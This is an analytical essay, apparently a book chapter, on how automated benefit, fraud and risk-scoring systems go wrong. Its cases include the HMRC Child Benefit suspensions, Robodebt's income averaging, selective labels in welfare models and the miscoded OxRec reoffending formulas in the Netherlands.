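In its press release, the National Audit Office said that HMRC had suspended payments to "over 8000" eligible claimants. This matches the 8,829 in the third row but leaves out another 5,327 who also lost their payments, which HMRC restored after it brought back a simpler payroll check. The two groups add up to 14,156 people, or 59% of the total. By late July 2026, HMRC's own count of eligible claimants had reached about 14,400.

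The older figure of 17,000 comes from January 2026, when HMRC told MPs that it had resumed payments to 17,048 people, 71% of those affected. HMRC later found that its early figures wrongly included cases that staff had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of HMRC's letter to the committee. The corrected figure for the end of December is 12,800. The best current estimate is therefore that about six in ten of the suspended claimants were eligible.

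Early reports also understated how many people were ineligible. By the end of November, HMRC had found only 1,019 ineligible claimants, so newspapers could fairly report that 4.3% of the suspended parents had been claiming wrongly. But people who still lived in the UK had good reason to reply quickly, while those who had left often didn't reply, and their cases stayed open until the deadlines passed. By the end of February, HMRC had found 9,600 ineligible claimants. The number fell to 9,300 in July, or 39% of the suspended parents, after some claimants asked HMRC to reconsider.

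The dropped payroll check does not explain the fall in the ineligible share from 54% to 38%, because the table counts people cleared by that check in both columns. Dropping it meant that 5,327 people lost payments they should have kept, but it did not change their share of the matches. HMRC attributes the fall to letting claimants in the rollout confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which may have let some ineligible people through. The five-year look-back is another plausible cause, and the figures can't separate the two.

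### A year's wages spread over 26 fortnights

In the Child Benefit case, a record was missing. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which raised debts against benefit recipients from July 2015 to November 2019, used a record that was too coarse for its purpose. The benefits agency, Centrelink, based each fortnight's payment on what a person earned in that fortnight. To look for overpayments, the scheme used yearly income from the tax office and assumed that people had earned it evenly over the year.

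Suppose someone earns $2,600 a fortnight for 10 fortnights and has no work for the other 16 fortnights of the year. Dividing the $26,000 total by 26 gives $1,000 a fortnight. The yearly total is still right, but the calculation assigns $16,000 to fortnights in which the person earned nothing.

To see how this becomes a debt, take an invented benefit of $550 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100:

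| | Each of 10 fortnights with work | Each of 16 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,600 | $0 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $0 | $550 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $100 | $100 |

This person claims only when out of work and correctly receives 16 × $550 = $8,800. The averaged figures would entitle them to only $1,600 for those 16 fortnights, so the program calculates an overpayment of $7,200 when they owe nothing. The rule worked for people with steady wages, because their average equalled their actual earnings, but it failed for people with irregular work, who are common among benefit recipients.

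A caseworker with the payslips could have corrected this in minutes, but the scheme left recipients to prove the average wrong. According to Moynihan's *Robodebt*, the first letters gave no telephone number and did not state which period the supposed overpayment covered. People had to respond on a website, where many clicked "Next" to find out how to object. Text at the bottom of the page explained that clicking it meant admitting the overpayment and agreeing to repay it. If people did not respond after several notices, the agency registered the debt, took any tax refund they were due and passed the remaining debt to private collectors.

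Compliance officers warned their managers about the scheme in early 2016, and that December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, asked the government to suspend it. Moynihan, who has studied the case as an example of failed automation, points out that the government measured the scheme's success by gross savings, so a false debt counted as a success if somebody paid it.

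The scheme wrongly claimed almost $2 billion from around 450,000 people, according to Information Age. It was officially recognised as unlawful in 2019, and a first class action settled for $112 million, which a court approved in 2021. A Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, later called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and the evidence it uncovered led to an appeal. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court set aside the old settlement and approved a new one in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

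The government will pay another $475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that about 125,000 people have registered for a share, which makes the average $3,800 each. Legal and administrative costs bring the settlement to $548.5 million. The lawyers expect to start paying before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

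### Two paydays in one month

A complete and accurate record can still mislead if a rule applies dates too literally. Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, depends on what a person earns in each monthly "assessment period". Employers report wages to HMRC as they pay them, and the benefit system adds up the wages that arrived in the period.

Suppose a woman's assessment period runs from 30 April to 30 May, and her employer pays her on the last working day of each month. Her April salary arrives on Thursday 30 April. Because 31 May is a Sunday, her May salary arrives on Friday 29 May, in the same period. The next period runs from 31 May to 29 June, but her June salary arrives on 30 June, so that period contains no salary. Every record is correct, but the benefit system counts two months' salary in the first period and none in the second, although her monthly pay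 has not changed.

This costs her money because parents may earn a certain amount in each period before their benefit falls. Suppose, using invented figures, that her full benefit is £1,400, her salary is £1,200, the allowance is £300, and she loses 63 pence of benefit for each pound she earns above the allowance. Over two ordinary months she gets £833 a month, or £1,666 in total. If both salaries fall in one period, she gets £77 for that period and £1,400 for the next, or £1,477 in total. She loses £189 because only one month's allowance is applied to her two salaries, and she has to manage for a month on very little benefit.

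Four working single mothers challenged the rule. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal in London accepted the government's reading of the regulations, so the program was doing what the law said. But the court held that it was irrational, and so unlawful, for the minister not to make an exception for people whose payday and assessment period clashed in this way. Judges in England rarely find a government policy irrational. The government had defended the rule partly by arguing that an automated system needs simple, fixed dates. It changed the regulations later that year to let officials move a salary into a different period.

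The ruling is an unusual remedy because it corrects the rule itself. Each of the women could have appealed against her own payment, but the payment was correct on the court's reading of the regulations, whereas Robodebt's victims had a false figure to dispute.

### Silence and mistakes counted as fraud

Michigan went further than Australia and treated conflicts between records as evidence of dishonesty. In 2013 the state introduced a system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment insurance. According to *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), over two years it accused more than 40,000 people without any human involvement and demanded repayment with penalties of 400%. Someone with a supposed overpayment of $1,000 would be billed $5,000. More than a thousand of the people falsely accused declared bankruptcy.

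Two records can disagree without dishonesty because an employer entered the wrong date or a claimant misunderstood a question. Gilman, a law professor who represents benefit claimants, reports that MiDAS did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes, that its data was incomplete and that its notices led people to admit to fraud inadvertently. In a federal lawsuit, claimants alleged that it spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter, which would be the same error as Robodebt's. Under that method, someone who worked in January, lost the job in February and claimed benefits in March would seem to have earned wages while claiming.

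The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its accusations were wrong, comes from the first part of the state's own review, which covered 22,427 findings that the computer had made without staff. About 31,000 further cases were still awaiting review when the *Detroit Free Press* reported the figure in January 2017, so the evidence doesn't support applying it to all 40,000 accusations. The figure also measures only whether the finding of fraud was wrong, and some of the people wrongly accused may still have been overpaid by mistake.

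Treating silence as confirmation hides errors as well as causing them. A program might flag 1,000 people, half of them wrongly, and one in five of the wrongly flagged people might not reply because the letter went to an old address or looked like a scam. An agency that counts silence as confirmation would then record 600 correct flags instead of 500. Worse letters would make the program look even more accurate.

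The Child Benefit figures have this weakness too. In January 2026 HMRC still had about 5,600 open cases in which claimants had not replied, and it assumed they had left the country. Most of them probably had, since a parent whose payments have stopped has a strong reason to get in touch. The mother in Yorkshire ignored her letter as a likely scam but called when the money failed to arrive. But HMRC counted some of its 9,300 ineligible claimants as ineligible because they did not reply, and nobody has checked where a sample of them live.

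### When a match only opens an enquiry

The case for the Child Benefit match is still quite strong. HMRC estimates that overpayments cost £270 million a year, and unreported moves abroad are one of the main causes. In the pilot, 61% of enquiries found an ineligible claimant, compared with 50% in HMRC's other Child Benefit checks. (The 54% in the table is lower because it also counts people whom the payroll check cleared before any enquiry.) The obvious alternative is to ask all 6.9 million families to confirm regularly that they still qualify, which would inconvenience everyone and presumably cut off some eligible people who failed to reply.

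HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before the cost of the work. This is based on an estimate of about 9,500 ineligible claims, or roughly £6,300 each. A family with one child gets about £1,400 a year, so the estimate must include several years of payments for many families. The saving is real if those families would otherwise have gone on claiming, but HMRC has not already recovered £60 million. The audit office concluded that HMRC should keep trying such methods and manage the risks better.

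Neither the savings nor the pilot's results required HMRC to stop payments before asking parents where they lived. A missing return flight is a sensible reason to ask, but it is weak evidence that a family has moved abroad, particularly as only a small minority of families do and even rare gaps in the travel data can produce many false matches.

HMRC has rebuilt the process along these lines. Since March 2026 it has checked payroll records first and given claimants at least a month to reply before suspending anything, then another month before a final decision. The Home Office now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys in the match. HMRC leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the supposed absence. It has also shortened the forms and no longer asks for letters from schools and doctors.

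By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new rules and closed about 650, of which almost half found an ineligible claimant. Marks presents this as an improvement on the 39% in the first rollout. However, the 39% includes people whom the payroll check now removes before an enquiry starts. Without them, the first rollout's rate was also about half (9,010 of 18,467 cases, on the audit office's figures). So there is no sign yet that the enquiries have become better at finding ineligible people. Most of the new cases are still open, though, and the rate may change, as it did sharply in the first rollout.

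The new process has a similar success rate but does much less harm. Half the people who receive a letter are still eligible, but they now keep receiving payments while they look for their bank statements. However, people who have left the country are paid for a month or two longer. For a family with one child, that costs about £120 to £230, which seems a reasonable amount to risk to avoid cutting off a family that never moved.

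HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million over five years that it first predicted. To make up some of the difference, it proposes to extend the look-back period again, this time deliberately. It promises to exclude absences that ended before the family was awarded the benefit, and not to investigate anyone twice for the same missing flight.

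## Learning only from the cases officials chose to examine

HMRC's pilot began with a random sample, so HMRC could learn from it about Child Benefit claimants in general. Most records of past checks don't come from random samples. A benefits office finds out whether a claim is wrong only if somebody checks it, and a court finds out whether a defendant would come back for trial only if a judge releases them. Researchers call such records *selective labels* because they contain outcomes only for the people officials chose to examine or release. A model fitted to these records reflects officials' habits in choosing cases as well as facts about the people in them.

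### Two districts with the same error rate

Suppose an office pays 1,000 claimants in each of two districts, and 5% of the claims in each contain an error. The office distrusts district A and checks 400 claims there, but only 100 in district B.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 50 | 50 |
| Claims checked | 400 | 100 |
| Errors found | 20 | 5 |
| Error rate if unchecked claims count as clean | 2% | 0.5% |
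| Error rate among checked claims | 5% | 5% |

If the office records every unchecked claim as clean, a model will learn that claims from district A are four times as risky. The recorded rate for people with features *x* is the product of two numbers:

$$P(\text{error found} \mid x) = P(\text{checked} \mid x) \times P(\text{error} \mid x, \text{checked})$$

In this example the second number is the same in both districts, so the whole difference comes from the first number, which reflects the office rather than the claimants.

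Fitting the model to checked claims alone removes the first number, and here it gives the right answer for both districts. But it works only if officials picked claims at random, or for reasons that are included in the model's data. Suppose the 100 claims they checked in district B had all been reported by somebody, and 30 contained an error. The other 900 claims contain the remaining 20 errors, a rate of about 2%. A model without data on the reports will estimate the risk in district B at 30%, six times the true rate, and rank district B far above district A.

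If the office has never checked a certain kind of claim, leaving out unchecked claims means the training data contain no evidence about that kind. If it has checked only a few, the error rate it finds can differ widely from the true rate by chance. Even five errors in 100 random checks are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

### How one year's checks shape the next

The office now uses the model to divide next year's 500 checks in proportion to the learned risks, 2% and 0.5%. District A gets 400 checks and district B gets 100, as before. On average, the office will again find 20 errors in A and 5 in B, which matches the model's predictions. An auditor who compared the predictions with the new records would conclude that the model was accurate.

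If the office instead sends all 500 checks to the district with the higher score, it finds about 25 errors in A and none in B. The recorded rate in B falls to zero, and under this rule nobody will check a claim there again. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) shows the same mechanism in a program that sends patrols to wherever earlier patrols found crime. The program can end up sending nearly all patrols to one area, even if the areas have similar crime rates.

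One remedy is to divide the number of errors found by the chance that a claim was checked. In district A, where 20 errors were found and each claim had a 40% chance of being checked, this gives an estimate of 50 errors in total. In district B, where 5 were found and the chance was 10%, the estimate is also 50. The method works only if the office knows how likely each claim was to be checked and every claim had some chance of being checked.

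The more dependable remedy is to check some claims at random, as Caf did for the 12,000 files behind its current model. At the success rates of the earlier French model, an agency would lose about 20 finds for every 100 checks it moved from targeted to random selection. I think most agencies should accept that loss, since they otherwise have no sound way to tell whether their model works.

### Judges who release more and judges who release less

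No court will release defendants at random to collect data, so the bail version of this problem needs a different solution. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) found one in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which is also the main evidence that officials make serious errors when they decide without an algorithm. Their data covered about 758,000 defendants who had bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released nearly three quarters of them, and about 15% of those released later failed to appear in court. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk of failing to appear, so the researchers trained their algorithm to predict it. The algorithm used the current charge, criminal record and age, among other features, but not race.

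The judges' decisions poorly matched the model's predicted risks. They released 48.5% of the defendants the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court. But this doesn't show that the model would have done better overall, because nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

The researchers used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, even though the court's rota gives them similar defendants. For example, a lenient judge and a strict judge might each have 100 comparable defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 fail to appear. The model then chooses ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90. The outcomes of all 90 are on record, so the researchers don't have to guess whether those ten would have appeared. If six of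 the ten had failed to appear, the model would leave 80 people free with 12 failures, compared with the strict judge's 15.

In the real data, the model could match the improvement that somewhat stricter judges achieved over the most lenient ones while jailing only about half as many extra people. The stricter judges had picked their additional detainees from the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just jailing the next-riskiest defendants.

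The study's best-known figures depend on a stronger assumption. The researchers projected that if the model made all the decisions, failures to appear would fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population could shrink by up to 41.9% with no more failures. (The study uses "crime" as shorthand for failure to appear, which is why its results are often summarized as a fall in crime.) Because the model would release some people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to assume that these people would have behaved like released defendants with the same features. If judges jailed people partly because of something they noticed in the courtroom, such as threats or signs of drug use, that assumption makes the model look better than it is.

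However, there is some evidence that what judges notice in the courtroom misleads them more than it helps. The researchers built a second model that predicted each judge's decision from the recorded features, and its decisions produced better results than the judges' own. Judges would apparently have done better by following their usual practice more consistently.

Another objection is that judges may have aims besides making sure defendants appear in court. A judge might release a risky defendant who cares for small children, or jail a less risky one who seems violent. Both decisions would count as mistakes in a model based only on missed court dates. The researchers replied that their release rule would also reduce re-arrests, including for violent crime, and could do so while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants. This answers the objection about violence fairly well,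 but not the one about children, because the data had no information about them.

Rambachan (2024) took up this objection in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. He asked whether any plausible set of preferences, combined with accurate beliefs about risk, could explain each New York judge's decisions. He found that at least 20% of the judges made decisions that no such combination could explain. This finding is more cautious and more reliable than the headline projections.

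All of these results come from calculations on old cases, in which judges had no score to follow or ignore. Liu and colleagues point out that where American courts have introduced risk scores and jail populations have fallen, it is hard to separate the effect of the scores from that of wider reforms by prosecutors.

### Rotterdam's 12,707 investigations

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to around 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, it used a machine-learning model to rank them for fraud investigations. This model was separate from SyRI, the national risk system that a Dutch court stopped in 2020. The city trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations, using 315 features. These included age, sex, knowledge of Dutch, the length of a person's last relationship and caseworkers' notes on things like appearance.

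WIRED and Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and, through a mistake by the city, its training data, and described both in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The journalists rebuilt the scoring process, ran typical profiles through it and changed one feature at a time. Being a woman, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise the score. For certain comment fields, the model used only whether a caseworker had written something, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

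The model may have been right to give these groups higher scores, but the scores can't prove it, because the city had not chosen all of the 12,707 cases at random. If the single mothers in the records were mostly ones investigators already had grounds to suspect, as in the example of the reported claims, the records would exaggerate the risk from single mothers in general. With 315 features and fewer than 13,000 cases, many combinations of features would also have been rare, so the model would have judged people with those combinations from only a handful of similar cases.

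Rotterdam's audit office warned in 2021 that features such as language skills could produce biased results. The city stopped using the model that year.

### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam knew about these failures when it designed Smart Check, a model for flagging new welfare applications that needed a closer look. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, followed the project from design to cancellation.

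The city used only 15 features, among them a person's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out nationality and gender, as well as postcodes, which can reveal a person's background. The model was an *explainable boosting machine*, a type that shows each feature's separate contribution to the score. The city consulted outside experts and its Participation Council, an advisory group that includes welfare recipients. Many of the group's members opposed the project throughout because they did not want a computer to treat applicants as suspects, however fairly it did so.

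Smart Check learned from about 3,400 earlier investigations. In tests, the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch people, although it was not given anyone's nationality. The developers responded by *reweighting* the training data, or making some past cases count for more than others. In a simple version of this method, suppose investigators found a problem in 60 of 100 cases involving migrants and in 40 of 100 others. Each migrant's case with a problem then counts as 50/60, or 0.83 of a case, and each one without a problem counts as 50/40, or 1.25. The weights are swapped for the other group, so both groups have a problem rate of 50% and the model is less likely to learn to treat them differently. On the old data, reweighting removed most of the difference in wrong flags.

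In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications over about three months. The model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did without being any better at finding the ones with problems. The city ended the project that November and left the selection to its caseworkers.

Selective labels probably explain part of this result. Reweighting balanced the groups among people Amsterdam had investigated, but the pilot covered everyone who applied, and the two populations may differ in many ways. Chance may also have contributed, because a pilot of this size contains few wrong flags in any one group. The city found the problem only because it tested the model on new applications before relying on it, and it had already decided to stop if the results were poor.

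### Advance payments in Britain

New claimants of Universal Credit usually wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance, which they repay later. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025. A machine-learning model scores the requests, and a member of staff reviews those it rates high-risk before the DWP pays them.

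*Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) uses 51 freedom-of-information requests to establish much of what outsiders know about DWP's Universal Credit advances model. DWP staff built the model from past advance claims, and it went live in May 2022. The training data included earlier fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. The model would therefore reflect the habits of the staff who made those referrals, but nobody outside DWP can judge how strongly. DWP's official transparency record from December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, confirms that the model's target comes from the outcomes of past requests. It omits the description of the training data on the grounds that publishing it could help fraudsters.

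DWP took a sensible precaution against selective labels by also sending staff a random sample of low-risk requests. Staff aren't told the score or that a model made the referral. DWP can therefore look for fraud that the model misses, and a high score can't influence the outcome that DWP later uses to test the model.

DWP's fairness assessment *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that high-risk requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a random comparison sample. It describes this sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". Presumably DWP draws the same fraction of each kind or adjusts the result afterwards. If half the sample were high-risk and the result weren't adjusted, the sample's fraud rate would be at least half the high-risk rate, so the ratio couldn't exceed 2.

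The assessment also compares groups. The first column of figures below shows how likely the model was to refer a request, relative to the comparison group. The second shows how likely a referral was to be correct. A referral counts as correct if a member of staff refused the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
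| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

For people over 66 the referral figure was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

DWP regards a result as good if both figures lie on the same side of 1. The model fails that standard for older claimants, because it refers them more often and those referrals are more often wrong. DWP points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances. That could explain why the model refers many requests that give a certain age, but not why those referrals are wrong more often.

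The standard is also too generous to the model on couples, whose result DWP counts as good. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from single claimants, and 30 of these referrals are correct. It would then refer 83 of every 10,000 requests from couples, and about 6 of those referrals would be correct. Couples would have 77 wrong referrals and single claimants 70, although the model refers couples less often. The true share of correct referrals is not public, but if it is above about 21% for single claimants, couples are wrongly referred more often. By the same arithmetic, non-UK nationals are wrongly referred at least 2.2 times as often as UK nationals, whatever the true share.

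A wrong referral does little harm to most people. When staff approved an advance after a referral, half of the applicants waited no more than a day longer than other applicants. But that figure excludes anyone staff refused by mistake, and these people had asked for money to live on.

Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could test, because too few of the people referred had answered its optional questions about ethnicity, disability and other matters. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports Amnesty International's objection that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". An earlier internal analysis had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP has promised to retrain the model.

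In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) explains that DWP had shown IMA staff confidential material, which satisfied them that nationality is not a feature of the model. But that doesn't explain the figure of 2.27. Other features may act as proxies for nationality, as in Amsterdam.

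### What the model saves, and what DWP told Parliament

DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, or at most £1.7 million a year, through about 7,000 requests that staff refused after a referral. DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25. The model's savings are small compared with the top of that range, but if the true figure is near the bottom, there is little fraud or error left to stop. DWP argues that its controls as a whole have prevented far more fraud, some of it presumably by deterring people from trying. It did not tell Trendall whether the model has saved more than it cost.

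In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, how many of these referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave none of the figures. The word "directly" makes the answer defensible, because the Advances model refers requests to a member of staff, who decides what to do next. But DWP had published referral rates by age for that model 15 months earlier, and describes it as a fraud prevention control in its own assessment. An MP who relied on the answer alone could easily conclude that no such model existed.

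Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a live test of another model, which helps choose existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews. These reviews check whether claimants get the right amount and can uncover underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud, according to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. DWP says staff will make all the decisions.

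The stakes are higher than for advances, because a review concerns money that a household already lives on. DWP can also train later versions of the model on the records these reviews will produce. If the model comes to choose nearly all the reviews, DWP will gradually stop finding errors in the claims the model scores as low-risk, including underpayments that claimants may never notice. Choosing a fixed share of reviews at random, like the low-risk sample for advances, would prevent that.

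## Wrong weights, swapped formulas and borrowed data

An agency can choose a sensible target, collect plenty of past cases and still get wrong scores if someone mistypes a number or borrows a model built on different people. Both happened with OxRec, the Oxford tool that Dutch probation services use to estimate whether a suspect or offender will commit another crime. In 2023 and 2024 they used it about 43,500 times a year, and its percentages went into reports for prosecutors and judges. In 2025 the Inspectorate of Justice and Security compared the services' software with the published model and reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* that the two had differed since the services introduced the software in 2018.

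### From 13 answers to a risk band

A probation officer answers 13 questions about a person. They cover sex, age, length of detention, whether the current conviction is for violence, whether an earlier one was, marital status, education, job, income, neighbourhood, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. Each answer has a weight. For violent reoffending, being a woman takes 1.364 off the total and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. The software then puts the total into a formula from the tool's Dutch trial, which Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019) published in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*:

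$$\text{risk} = 1 - S^{\,\exp\left(m\,(c\, +\, \text{total})\right)}$$

*S* is roughly the share of people with a total of zero who stay free of new convictions. The multiplier *m* stretches or shrinks everybody's total, and the small constant *c* stands in for a feature that the Dutch version leaves out. Prisoners and non-prisoners have separate formulas because non-prisoners reoffend less. These are the values for any new offence within two years:

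| | *S* | *m* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | 0.4450 | 0.8604 | −0.0392 |
| Non-prisoners | 0.5612 | 0.7741 | −0.0392 |

Finally, the software assigns a risk band. For general reoffending, a risk below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium and above 50% is high. For violent reoffending, the cut-offs are 10% and 30%. Other tools that the same officers use have different cut-offs.

### A wrong weight and two swapped formulas

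Take a man outside prison who misuses drugs. Suppose his other weights add up to −0.5, an invented figure. The published drug weight for general reoffending is 0.571, so his total is 0.071 and his risk is

$$1 - 0.5612^{\,\exp\left(0.7741 \times (-0.0392 + 0.071)\right)} = 44.7\%$$

The services' software used a drug weight of 0.512. That makes his total 0.012 and his risk 43.2%, which is 1.5 percentage points too low. An error of this size changes the band only for people whose correct risk is less than two points above a cut-off.

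The other main fault did far more damage. The software used the prisoner formula for non-prisoners and the non-prisoner formula for prisoners. The table shows the combined effect on this man and on a prisoner with the same total who has served a year. (It ignores the weight for length of detention, which only the prisoner formula uses.)

| | Published model | Services' software |
|---|---|---|
| Man outside prison | 44.7%, medium | 54.7%, high |
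| Man who has served a year | 56.5%, high | 43.2%, medium |

The swap nearly erased the difference between prisoners and non-prisoners. In the Dutch trial, 28% of non-prisoners and 44% of prisoners reoffended within two years. The wrong formula would give a risk of 35% both to a non-prisoner whose correct risk was 28% and to a prisoner whose correct risk was 44%.

A third fault happened to cancel the swap for some people. The software treated prisoners held for less than six months as non-prisoners, so the swap gave them the prisoner formula, which was the right one. Correcting only the swap would give the wrong formula to this group, which made up 76% of the prisoners in the Dutch trial.

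### Weights from Swedish prisons

The developers fitted OxRec's weights to 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons at some point between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch services apply it to prisoners, to convicted people outside prison and to suspects whom no court has convicted. Before adopting it, they asked the developers to test it on 15,401 Dutch people assessed in 2011 and 2012. Fazel and colleagues found considerable differences from the Swedish group:

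| | Swedish prisoners | Dutch prisoners | Dutch non-prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending within two years | 59% | 44% | 28% |
| Violent reoffending within two years | 21% | 16% | 11% |
| Current offence violent | 38% | 54% | 65% |
| Drug misuse | 23% | 30% | 16% |
| In work | 25% | 25% | 51% |

Dutch prisoners had more drug problems and more violent offences than Swedish prisoners but reoffended less, so the Swedish model predicted far too much crime. The researchers recalibrated it by choosing a new *S* and a new multiplier *m*, always below 1, for each Dutch group. For general reoffending among non-prisoners, *m* is 0.7741, so every feature counts about 23% less than in Sweden.

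Recalibrating with a single multiplier shrinks all the weights by the same proportion. If drug misuse mattered as much in the Netherlands as in Sweden but income mattered half as much, the recalibrated model would get both weights wrong. Recalibration also cannot raise the AUC within each group. For violent reoffending, the AUC was 0.68 in the Netherlands and, according to the Inspectorate, 0.75 in Sweden.

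The developers dispute that the tool relies on old Swedish data. One of them, Seena Fazel, says in the NL Times article *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) that they revised and adapted the model for the Dutch population. That is true of the overall level of risk, but the relative sizes of the weights still come from the Swedish data.

Their plan for the trial allowed them to estimate new weights if recalibration proved insufficient. They didn't do this because the predicted totals matched the actual ones after recalibration, and because they had set out to test a tool rather than build a new one. They had enough data to estimate new weights. A rule of thumb they cite is to have at least ten reoffenders per feature, and even the rarest outcome, violent reoffending among non-prisoners, had about 700 cases.

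An AUC of 0.68 is not unusual for this kind of tool. The researchers cite American field studies in which a widely used competitor had an AUC of 0.63. OxRec did somewhat better in England, where *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUC of 0.71 for 1,770 people. Borrowing a model can therefore be reasonable if the borrower tests it and keeps testing it.

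A service that borrows weights also has to define the features in the same way. For 11 of the 13 features, the Dutch definitions differ from the Swedish ones used to set the weights. In Sweden, a person counted as working if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. The Dutch services also count volunteering and looking after children. For alcohol, the Swedish data had a diagnosis, while the Dutch trial used a note that someone was "drinking a lot". The education categories differ so much that 6% of Swedish prisoners but 42% of Dutch ones fell into the highest category.

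A weight fitted to one definition may be too large or too small for another. The researchers thought the new definitions might be one reason for the lower AUC, and they recommended more precise definitions for everyday use.

### Why dropping a feature means refitting

The original model had 15 features. The Dutch version leaves out migration background, because using it would be direct discrimination, and severe mental illness, because the trial had no data on it. Leaving a feature out of a fitted model is difficult because each weight depends on which other features are in the model.

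Suppose 20% of people who have a job and don't misuse drugs reoffend. Unemployment adds 10 percentage points to that risk, and drug misuse adds 20. Half the people are unemployed, and 60% of them misuse drugs, compared with 10% of those in work. An agency then drops drug misuse from its model. It keeps the 10-point weight for unemployment and adds the average effect of drug misuse to everyone's predicted risk, which is 35% of 20 points, or 7 points.

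| | In work | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual reoffending | 22% | 42% |
| Old weights plus 7 points for everyone | 27% | 37% |
| Refitted weights | 22% | 42% |

The old weights still give the right average for the whole population, 32%, but their estimates are five points too high for one group and five too low for the other. Refitting would double the weight for unemployment, because unemployment would also stand in for drugs. If the agency dropped the feature to avoid discrimination, refitting would partly restore its effect through the remaining features.

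OxRec's developers used the shortcut in the middle row for migration background. The tool gives everyone 30.75% of that factor's weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. Fazel and colleagues considered this harmless once they had recalibrated the baseline, but recalibration corrects only the average risk estimate, and estimates for individuals can still be wrong.

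The weight for migration background is negative (−0.1275 for general reoffending), so in the Swedish data people with a migration background reoffended slightly less than others with the same answers. With the feature included, the man outside prison in the earlier example would have a risk of 42.5% if he had a migration background and 45.7% if he didn't. The Dutch formula gives him 44.7% either way. Leaving out the feature to prevent discrimination therefore raised the scores of people with a migration background by about two percentage points in cases like his.

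The software assumes that nobody has a severe mental illness, such as psychosis, and officers cannot enter one. The Inspectorate objects that people who do have such an illness get scores that are too low. Fazel replied that the effect is minimal because no more than 3% of comparable groups are affected. His reply addresses the average effect, but the Inspectorate's objection is about the scores of the people affected. The published formulas list severe mental illness as missing only for violent reoffending, so the score for general reoffending probably never used it.

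### What the 21% counts

To measure the combined effect, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, just over 2.9 million. It calculated each score twice, once with the developers' full model and once as the services' software did it. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* reports how often the band changed:

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same band | 78.8% | 94.2% |
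| Band too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Band too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

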